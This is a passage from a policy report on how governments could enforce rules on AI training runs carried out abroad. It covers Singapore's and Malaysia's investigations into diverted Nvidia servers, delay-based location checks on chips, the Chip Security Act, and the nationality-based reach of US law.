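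American export law gave the suppliers a reason to ask who would use the servers, and lying to them was a crime under Singapore's ordinary fraud law. Singapore can therefore punish someone who lies to evade an American rule without applying that rule. It has treated tariffs the same way. In June 2026, Singapore Customs' *Three Companies and Three Individuals Charged Over Alleged Scheme* (2026) announced charges over mattresses worth more than S$23 million, whose origin the sellers had allegedly misdeclared to avoid US import duties.

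By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies in the server investigation, and the cases were still pending. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that the latest charges concern 917 servers, which two companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. The charges as reported don't give the type of chip. As a rough indication of scale, if each server held eight H100s, there would be about 7,300 chips, which at 40% utilization could perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the EU's threshold.

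Singapore's main difficulty has been getting evidence from abroad. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister says "we have no visibility beyond our borders". He needed American records from the suppliers and Malaysian records of where the servers went next. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Singapore has asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 for help getting information from Super Micro, and has received little. Super Micro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore. Either way, the United States has been slow to help a host country investigate possible evasion of its own export rule.

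### Malaysia controls chips on their way out

Since July 2025, anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance American AI chips from or through Malaysia has needed a permit from the trade ministry under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* explains that importing them requires no permit. The ministry therefore has little information about the chips that arrive, even though it has legal authority over their export. On December 1, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of Nvidia chip buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

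His ministry doesn't know who the data centers' Chinese customers are either. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* finds this understandable, since operators never had to report their customers and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not know themselves, because a colocation company rents space and power to tenants with their own servers and sees little of what runs on them.

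Johari announced a partial remedy on November 12, 2026. A new law would make data centers disclose their locations, their electricity use, how many GPUs (the chips used for AI) they import, and which operators and large cloud companies are behind them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He later limited the chip disclosures to GPUs under US export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). The ministry says it is already gathering customer information, but the government doesn't expect to put its data center bill to Parliament until 2027.

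The power figures are meant to reveal chips that have disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that nobody can count accelerators from an electricity meter, and a simple calculation supports this. If a tenant declares 10,000 of Nvidia's B300s, at 2.2 kilowatts per chip plus overheads, the site should draw between 26 and 33 megawatts at full load. If the tenant has secretly shipped 2,000 of them to China, the remaining 8,000 should draw between 21 and 26 megawatts. A reading of 26 megawatts would fit both cases. Malaysia would need serial numbers and people to check them on site to tell which is true, and Johari hasn't said whether the law will provide for either.

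Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub for Nvidia chips. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that the trade ministry leads the investigation, working with customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. The home minister would not say whether investigators had found evidence of diversion. The trade ministry also makes routine visits to data centers.

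None of this restricts what a tenant does with chips that stay in Malaysia. Johari said of one company under suspicion that if it bought the GPUs for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law" would apply (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The permit rule would not have applied to the Chinese engineers who carried their hard drives to Malaysia, because they took home only files.

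### The Megaspeed investigations

Johari was asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed began as the Singapore unit of a Chinese video game company and joined Nvidia's cloud partner program in November 2023. It installed Nvidia servers in Malaysia and rented computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle*, put Megaspeed's purchases at about $2 billion, and Malaysiakini later cited $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026.

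Renting chips to Alibaba was generally lawful at the time. Megaspeed is suspected of also letting some of the hardware go to China. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some of Megaspeed's servers went to a company in Shanghai, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The same article says that one defendant in Singapore's server case took part in major decisions at Megaspeed, though prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed in that case.

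The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, but its Home Affairs Ministry says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the joint visit in June. The two governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months before one told the other.

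Nvidia's decision may not have cut off the supply. ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026) cites American media reports of more than $800 million in further chip purchases bound for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are right, Megaspeed probably found other sellers, since server makers also sell Nvidia's chips. ABC Color adds that some of Megaspeed's chips never physically entered Singapore, which limited what Singapore's police could investigate.

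In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had insufficient evidence against a former Megaspeed chief executive, returned her passport, and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating the company and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, and a host country can't question people who stay abroad, even though it can seize what is inside its borders.

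The US Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 23, 2026. By then, reports about the former executive's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive had turned the investigation into a political scandal, and the Treasury secretary had publicly complained about the delay. The department put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed's parent, its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries, and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed person as saying that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex never diverted chips.

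Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it has cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. It hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed also claims that American and Malaysian inspections found nothing wrong, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that a routine visit doesn't clear anyone. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. All three governments were still investigating in late November.

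Even if the Commerce Department started investigating on the last day of 2024, it took almost 23 months to blacklist the company. A developer could complete seven 90-day training runs in that time. Investigators can still look for smuggled servers years later, but a training run leaves the chips where they were, and the only evidence is in logs that someone may have deleted. A host country that starts investigating after a complaint will usually be too late to do anything about the run itself.

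### Thailand and Indonesia

Thailand and Indonesia feature here mainly because Megaspeed did business there. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* names Megaspeed (Thailand) among the blacklisted companies, and Malaysiakini reports that some of the chips allegedly went to Indonesian data centers. Thailand's 2019 strategic trade law covers items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, so it is an awkward basis for inquiries into a commercial AI cluster.

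Both countries are among the five for which BIS now requires a license to ship advanced chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence, so regulators shouldn't treat it as an assessment of either country's police or customs services. Before relying on either country, a regulator should find out whether any agency there registers chip imports, and whether any agency can make a colocation company identify its tenants. Malaysia still lacked this information after more than a year of investigation.

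### Why a host may hold back

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data centers made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The government will therefore want to reassure investors, and Johari has urged operators to proceed with their projects. If Malaysia closed a site for violating foreign safety rules, it would lose rent, jobs and some of its reputation with investors, while other countries would get most of the safety benefits.

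Hosts also want to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Head Topics' *PM Wong Warns Against Singapore-Washing Amid Nvidia Megaspeed Probe* reports that Prime Minister Wong welcomes Chinese investment that brings real business to Singapore. Prosecuting fraud fits this policy, because Singapore can tell China that it is protecting its own commercial reputation. Inspecting a Chinese developer's training run because an American law requires it would be much harder to explain to China.

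A shortage of inspectors is a weaker excuse, at least for counting chips. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 chips in Malaysia would fill about 4,500 eight-chip servers. If checking each server's serial number takes two minutes, one person could check them all in 150 hours, or about 19 working days. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are running. Even if all 55 were that large, which they aren't, a team of five could count everything in about a year. Checking a training run requires scarcer skills. The inspector has to use cluster logs to tell a large pretraining run from a thousand small experiments, and most people who know how to do that work for developers, which pay far more than a customs service does.

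The United States has tried to change these incentives. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), under the November 2026 rule the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List. Malaysia seems to respond to pressure. It adopted its permit rule after Washington pressed it to stem the flow of chips to China. Johari told operators to comply with the November rule two days after BIS issued it.

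This kind of pressure is better at producing new laws than diligent inspections, because Washington can easily see whether Malaysia has passed a law but not how thoroughly its officials inspect. Most countries that might adopt a training-stage rule also can't apply such pressure, since Malaysia would lose much more if the United States restricted its imports from Malaysia than if a country like Norway did.

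### Whether a host could check a training run

The existing powers reach a training run only by accident.

| Power | When it applies | What it could do about an unreported run |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's fraud offense | Someone lies to induce another person to act | Punish a developer that lied to its operator |
| Malaysia's permit rule | Controlled chips leave or cross the country | Nothing, because the chips stay where they are |
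| Malaysia's planned disclosures | A data center imports US-controlled GPUs | Show where the large clusters are |
| Joint visits with BIS | The host agrees, and BIS wants to check exported goods | Confirm that the chips are there |

Malaysia's disclosures would be the most useful starting point, because a home regulator that knew of a 30,000-chip cluster in Johor could ask its own developers whether they were renting it. But the announced disclosures don't include who is training a model, how much compute the run uses, or how the developer protects the weights.

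A home country could also borrow Singapore's approach by requiring its developers to give every foreign operator a signed statement that they have notified the home government of the run. If a developer lied to get the machines, the host might be able to prosecute it under ordinary fraud law, without adopting or even mentioning the foreign safety rule. Singapore's minister described fraud as inducing someone to act as they otherwise would not have, so this would work only if the operator had a policy of turning away developers that hadn't given notice. Nobody has tried this for training runs.

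For anything more, the two countries need an agreement. The usual channels for criminal cases depend heavily on both countries treating the conduct as a crime (dual criminality). In May 2024, Singapore arrested a man after the United States requested his extradition, accusing him of running an enormous network of hijacked computers (Bangkok Post's *Singapore wealth flows face renewed scrutiny in superhacker case*). Hacking and fraud are crimes in both countries, but failing to tell the American government about a training run is not a crime in Singapore. Even with willing partners, the arrest came 21 months after Singapore's police began working with the FBI on the case in August 2022.

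Securities regulators face a similar problem when a trader in one country breaks another country's rules. Under a multilateral memorandum drawn up in 2002 by IOSCO, their international organization, they collect records for one another, and the absence of a local violation is no ground for refusing. An agreement on training runs could copy that principle. It would need at least these terms:

- The host's law requires data center operators to record who directs each large run, which chips it uses and for how many hours, and to obtain this information from colocation tenants.
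- A named agency in the host country can collect those records for the foreign regulator and inspect the site, even if the developer has broken no local law.
- The agency answers within days, and can order the operator to preserve logs immediately.
- The home government tells the host which large runs its developers have reported and which subsidiaries they use abroad.
- Both sides keep trade secrets confidential, and inspectors never copy the model's weights.

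The fourth term may be what persuades a host to sign. Singapore and Malaysia have both complained that the US government won't give them enough information to enforce their own laws, so a government that offers this information doesn't have to rely on threats alone. The agreement could also let the host pause a run that nobody has reported, but this would be much harder to negotiate, because pausing a frontier run could waste about $11 million a day in rent and the developer would want to know who pays if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

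Countries considering similar safety rules would probably be the first to agree to help with enforcement, because they would get the same help in return. Countries competing for data center tenants have more reason to refuse, and a developer trying to avoid a rule would look for a site there.

### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the home country can order its own cloud company to produce records from the foreign site, so it needs the host mainly for unannounced inspections and seizures. It may also need the host's consent if local secrecy law bars the company from handing over the records.

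The host country matters most in Case B, where it, unlike the home country, has direct authority over the operator. The home regulator can still question the developer but needs the operator's records to check the answers. Without an agreement, an American developer that rented from a foreign company in Johor and filed no notice would not have violated any of the Malaysian measures described here.

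In Case C, the regulating country would ask the host to check on a developer from a third country, possibly one whose government the host doesn't want to offend. Singapore and Malaysia have shown they will investigate false declarations and missing chips, whoever the customer is, but neither has offered to supervise what a lawful tenant computes. Either would probably find it easier to adopt its own notice rule for every large run on its territory than to apply an American rule to Chinese tenants.

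## Verifying where chips are and whether they are training a model

Proposals to "track" AI chips can mean tracking where a chip is, who controls it, who uses it, or what it computes. An inspector can count every server in a Malaysian data center, for example, without learning what any of them computes.

In the hard-drive case, the chips were in Malaysia, and a data center there controlled them. A Chinese developer used them through a company in Kuala Lumpur to train a model.

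| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Response delays; inspections | Who owns or rents it |
| Who controls it? | Sales records; a register of owners; the lease | Whether the controller has sublet it |
| Who uses it? | The operator's customer records | What the customer runs |
| What does it compute? | Operator logs; power and network data; proposed on-chip records | Whether the law forbids it |

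*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses the categories of location, end user and end use. Its "end user" can be a company that buys chips or one that rents them. That is reasonable for export controls, but in offshore training the buyer and the renter are usually different companies, and a training-stage rule normally concerns the renter.

### How a delay limits a chip's distance

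In 2024 Brass and Aarne compared ways to establish a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found methods based on communication delays the most promising. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signature.
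3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v the signal's speed, T the round-trip time and p the time the chip needs to sign. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and p is ignored, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 km. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which such a chip could sign, because too large a p would make the chip seem closer than it is.

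Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. China's island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fiber. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip isn't in China. This holds even if part of the route is a radio link. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away.

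A slow reply is much harder to interpret. A 40-millisecond reply could come from a chip in China or from one in Johor on a congested connection. Using a proxy server doesn't normally help a smuggler, because the detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away.

A later guide with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to turn this limit into a usable estimate. Each landmark sends about 20 challenges and keeps the shortest time, the one least affected by congestion. Landmarks also measure delays to one another over known distances, and use the results to plot the greatest likely distance for each delay. That distance gives a circle around each landmark, and the chip should be where all the circles overlap.

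About 5% of the test measurements fall outside the curve, so a single bad reading proves little. Three in a row would happen only about once in 8,000 times if errors were independent, but a connection can stay badly routed for weeks. The guide therefore recommends comparing readings over hours or days and checking the route before opening an investigation.

### Accuracy in tests

Most of the published accuracy figures are for ordinary computers on the internet. The guide cites a 2022 study that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which focused on the United States, reports the same accuracy "for a large fraction of the area".

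An error of 100 km corresponds to about one millisecond of round-trip time. A location estimate with that error can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from Johor in Malaysia or Batam in Indonesia, which are within a few tens of kilometers of each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that sites near borders may need unusually high accuracy. To know which host country to contact, a regulator would need the street address from the operator or the seller.

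There is much less evidence from AI chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested whether measured delays could distinguish a rented cloud GPU's true location from 11 false ones around the world. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. The locations of the measuring points also need checking. Of the 169 that replied, one had an impossibly short delay because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

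Developers have also demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype rudimentary. They still rate the method as highly effective, though they say their ratings are judgments, not test results. The method evidently works on AI chips, but it needs a larger trial in several countries, with some participants trying to cheat.

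### Keys, missing chips and sampling

The delay shows only how far away the key is, so if someone with physical access to a chip extracted its key, another device could answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, instead propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware. They identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection around the key, which would require new hardware.

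Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes messages between the chip and the landmark. The processor must not be able to copy the key or use it from a distance.

Chips also can't reply while they are in a crate or a warehouse. Someone therefore needs to keep a register of which chips exist and where they should be, so that missing replies can be followed up. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep this register and pick a few serial numbers from it at random. The owner would then have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office.

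A small sample is enough to detect large losses. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of them is about (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose the site that declares 10,000 chips has secretly shipped 2,000 to China, a loss that its electricity meter might not reveal. A request for 20 random chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 were missing, BIS would need to request about 300 for a 95% chance. Returning 20 chips would hardly disturb the site. In a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. At that rate, this site would replace 45 a year.

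### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced a monitoring service in December 2025, later named Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described it as optional software that customers install themselves. It can read data from the chips but can't change their settings, and Nvidia said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The location feature measures communication delays to Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official told reporters that it was about as accurate as other internet-based services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

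The service is now generally available, and Nvidia offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two support attestation, the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. Many of the world's installed AI chips are H100s, which belong to the Hopper generation, so they can send data to the service but without this check.

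On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some foreign "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties. Nvidia could penalize violations by refusing further sales.

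Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were 100,000 B300s, they would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world total. The new requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which run much of the capacity abroad.

Fleet Intelligence also collects data on power, utilization and networking, which would help show whether a cluster is training a model. But Nvidia's announced requirement covers only the chips' identity and location. To get the other data, a regulator would need Nvidia's agreement or a law, and cloud customers would have good reason to object if nobody had told them about it.

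### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a legal requirement. A version from that August, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a location mechanism on covered chips before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them within a foreign country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026 also calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment.

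The bill doesn't require delay measurements. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would also have accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps the chips under its continuous and secure control. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), retelling an article in MIT Technology Review, describes similar options and calls signals from the chip the hardest to evade. If the final text keeps these alternatives, a company could comply without installing location software.

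On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defense act. Citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*, Eastland reports that the chairman's approval was the last one needed and that the bill had changed little. Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century, so enactment looks likely. But the bill wasn't yet law, and the negotiators hadn't released the final text.

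The Act would locate chips but would not switch them off. Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. His party will control both houses of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Congress may consider his proposal.

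### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the representatives put nothing in writing. His account matters less now that Nvidia requires some customers to use a tool of this kind. The objection is still partly valid for older chips without attestation and for accuracy near borders.

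TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors. Nvidia denies it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that location checks would extend functions the chips already have and add no new hardware vulnerabilities. But any new software can have flaws. Nvidia reduces the risk by publishing the program's source code and giving the program no power to change settings. The security objection is much stronger against Foster's next proposal than against this bill, because a mechanism that could shut chips down would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands.

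Location checks seem to pose little privacy risk for large data centers. Their location is rarely secret, and an estimate with an error of 100 km wouldn't show which building a chip is in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a design that reveals even less. The chip would measure its own distance from the landmarks and report only that it is in a permitted area.

Cost is also a weak objection to delay-based checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher landmark figure comes to a little over $2 per chip a year across the 5 to 6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China. Operators would also pay for installation and for handling false alarms. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that signals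 from the chip were also the cheapest option.

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) opposes adding provisions to the defense act that could harm the AI chip industry. Such provisions could drive buyers to other suppliers. A government that fears American surveillance might well prefer Chinese chips even if they are slower. But most commercial buyers want the fastest chips they can get, and they are unlikely to give those up over a free program that reports which country the chips are in. They would have more reason to change suppliers if the US government could switch off a data center they had paid for.

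### Evidence that a cluster is training a model

The guide to location verification does not cover the use of cloud chips in permitted countries, which is how most developers would train abroad. In the hard-drive case, every chip would have passed a location check because it was where its seller expected it to be, so detecting the training run requires other evidence.

Satellite images are the easiest evidence to get. They show buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, and Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can use them to follow construction and estimate a site's capacity. But they can't show what the chips are running, or even who owns them, as at Nusajaya.

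A site's electricity use limits how much computing it can have done, so power data is more useful for ruling out a large training run than for confirming one. The example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 400 gigawatt-hours on B300s, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 80. If the site's meter shows only 20 gigawatt-hours over six months, the site almost certainly didn't host such a run, even if the developer used its chips much more efficiently than the example assumes. A reading of 100 gigawatt-hours is ambiguous because serving users also takes electricity.

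The pattern of power use can give a little more evidence of whether chips are training a model. Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 models describes tens of thousands of chips raising and lowering their power use together during training, which caused swings of tens of megawatts. When chips serve users instead, their power use tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But operators have their own reasons to smooth out sudden swings, which strain the grid, and a site with several tenants blends their patterns.

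Network traffic has similar limits. Encryption hides what passes between a data center and the outside world, but not how much. A pretraining run might take in 330 terabytes of text at the start and send out 2 terabytes of weights at the end, with little in between, while a chatbot exchanges small messages with users all day. A developer can hide much of the initial transfer by bringing its data in suitcases. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize than pretraining, because much of the work is generating answers, as it is when a model serves users. A regulator would have to test all these signs at real sites before relying on them.

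The operator's logs are the best evidence available now. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which a cloud company adds up each customer's computing from its allocation logs, billing records and measured utilization, using the same multiplication as the European Commission's formula. The billing data already exists, and they think the method, though new, is possible within about a year.

These audits were designed for limits on how much computing a customer may buy, so they measure a customer's total and don't distinguish individual runs. The proposed reports would arrive only twice a year, so a developer could start a 90-day run just after one report and finish it three months before the next. A training-stage rule would need an alert when a customer first reserves enough chips for a covered run, and the logs would have to be kept for later checks. Colocation tenants would have to keep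 such logs too.

Records made by the chips could reduce the need to trust either company, but they are still only a proposal. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests having chips occasionally save a compact fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of its training data and settings. An inspector could later take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the recorded data and settings produce those weights. An unexplained fingerprint would point to a run that the developer hadn't declared.

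Shavit's scheme would fit a training-stage rule better than any product now on sale, because it would provide evidence of the training run itself. But it would need new firmware, secure storage on each chip, and developers willing to let inspectors repeat part of the training. Chips already installed abroad might never support it. A legislature drafting a rule today should rely on logs and treat on-chip records as a possible later addition.

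### Cases A, B and C

Location data can lead a regulator to a large cluster, but it doesn't show that the cluster is being used unlawfully. Suppose delay measurements confirm that 36,000 B200s are in Johor. The regulator then knows that the site could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. To show a violation, it still has to ask the operator to identify the tenant, check the logs to see what the tenant did, and find a law that the tenant broke.

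In Case A, the home country can order its own cloud company to hand over the logs, so it has little need for signals from the chips. Power data would help check whether the logs are complete. An American operator might also satisfy the Chip Security Act with a certificate, and the Act would then add little to what the government could already find out.

Location data is more useful in Case B, where the operator is foreign. Nvidia's audits, like Malaysia's planned disclosures, could give the Commerce Department a list of large foreign clusters to ask American developers about. The department would still need the operator's records to check the answers. A European regulator would also have to ask the US government or Nvidia for the list.

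In Case C, location checks work well against a foreign developer that has smuggled chips home, but they don't help against one that rents chips without moving them. Since November 2026, a Chinese developer's large rental in Malaysia has raised a licensing question, but the answer depends on where the tenant is headquartered and how large its share is, and location checks don't reveal either. If a French developer rented the same machines, even complete logs of a very large run wouldn't show a violation of American law, because no American rule requires that developer to report the run.

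## Regulating what a country's own nationals and companies do abroad

A government can put a duty on its own developers that applies wherever they train, whereas location checks, operators' logs and chip licenses all work through the hardware. A US duty of this kind would still bind an American company that rents chips in Norway, so this approach covers both Case A and Case B, whoever owns the data center.

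### What international law allows and what statutes leave out

In international law, a country's power to regulate its own nationals and companies abroad rests on the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues note that states invoke this principle less often than territory. The US Supreme Court relied on nationality in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Henry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored a subpoena to come home and testify in a corruption case, and a court in Washington fined him $60,000. The Supreme Court upheld the fine because he still owed duties as a citizen. The government could collect because he had left property in the United States.

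A company's nationality normally depends on where it is incorporated, as the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). A subsidiary incorporated in Norway is therefore Norwegian, even if a Californian developer owns every share. The nationality principle also covers only the power to make laws, so it doesn't entitle California or the US federal government to send inspectors to Norway.

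American courts add a second hurdle by presuming that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless its text clearly shows otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court refused on this ground to apply US securities fraud law to shares that Australians had bought in Australia. The presumption applies even when both parties are American. In a 1991 case, a US citizen who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia sued it for discrimination and lost because the civil rights statute didn't clearly cover jobs abroad.

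*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) sets out a two-step test for applying a US statute to a case that involves conduct abroad. The court first looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad, which can come from context as well as express words. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. Suppose a statute requires "any developer" to protect its model's weights during a large training run, without specifying a location, and a San Francisco developer carries out such a run in Norway. The relevant conduct is in Norway if the statute's focus is the security of the weights, but in San Francisco if the focus is the decision to start the run.

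Congress showed how to avoid the problem when it amended the civil rights statute later in 1991. The amended law expressly protects US citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that American employers control. It excuses an employer if complying would break the law of the workplace's country. A training-stage rule needs similar provisions on conduct abroad, controlled foreign companies and conflicts with foreign law.

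### Working models

Three American regimes already follow people and companies abroad, and a German law did so partly by accident.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Maximum prison term | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.6 of the EAR | US persons anywhere | Support for certain weapons, military intelligence and Chinese chip making | 20 years | Americans stopped work at Chinese chip makers within days |
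| Part 810 (nuclear) | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Help with producing nuclear material abroad | 10 years, or life for intent to harm the US or help another state | Two years in prison for one engineer in 2017 |
| Part 850 (investment) | US persons anywhere, with duties over foreign entities they control | Investment in certain Chinese technology companies | 20 years | About 100 notifications in 21 months |
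| German Stem Cell Act, before 2008 | Anyone under German criminal law | Import or use of unapproved embryonic stem cells | 3 years | No well-known prosecution, but much fear of one |

The first of these is the broadest. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (the current text of § 744.6) requires a US person to have a license to "support" the listed activities. Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist them. A companion provision, Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*, adds the words "wherever located", so a US person can break the rule while working abroad with only foreign equipment.

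In October 2022 BIS used this power against advanced chipmaking in China. ASML, the Dutch chip equipment maker, immediately told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC reportedly asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, who founded the equipment maker AMEC, has since reportedly given up his US citizenship.

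The rule was narrower than this reaction suggests. It covers people who authorize shipments, make deliveries or service equipment, but not those who do clerical work. BIS later exempted individuals employed by companies from the United States and allied countries, which would include ASML's American employees. The episode shows that a duty on individuals can work without a trial, but also that people abandon lawful work when they can't tell what the rule prohibits. A training-stage rule should normally bind the company, so that a junior engineer doesn't have to find out whether anyone has filed a notice for a run in Malaysia.

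BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies § 744.6 to AI. A US person may need a license to help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country, but only if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who helps Tencent train an ordinary chatbot would probably not need a license.

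BIS couldn't use this power to impose a general safety rule. As BIS explained when it rewrote the section in 2021, the Export Control Reform Act covers US persons' activities in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence and a few related subjects. Training a large commercial model in Norway isn't among them, so Congress would have to legislate.

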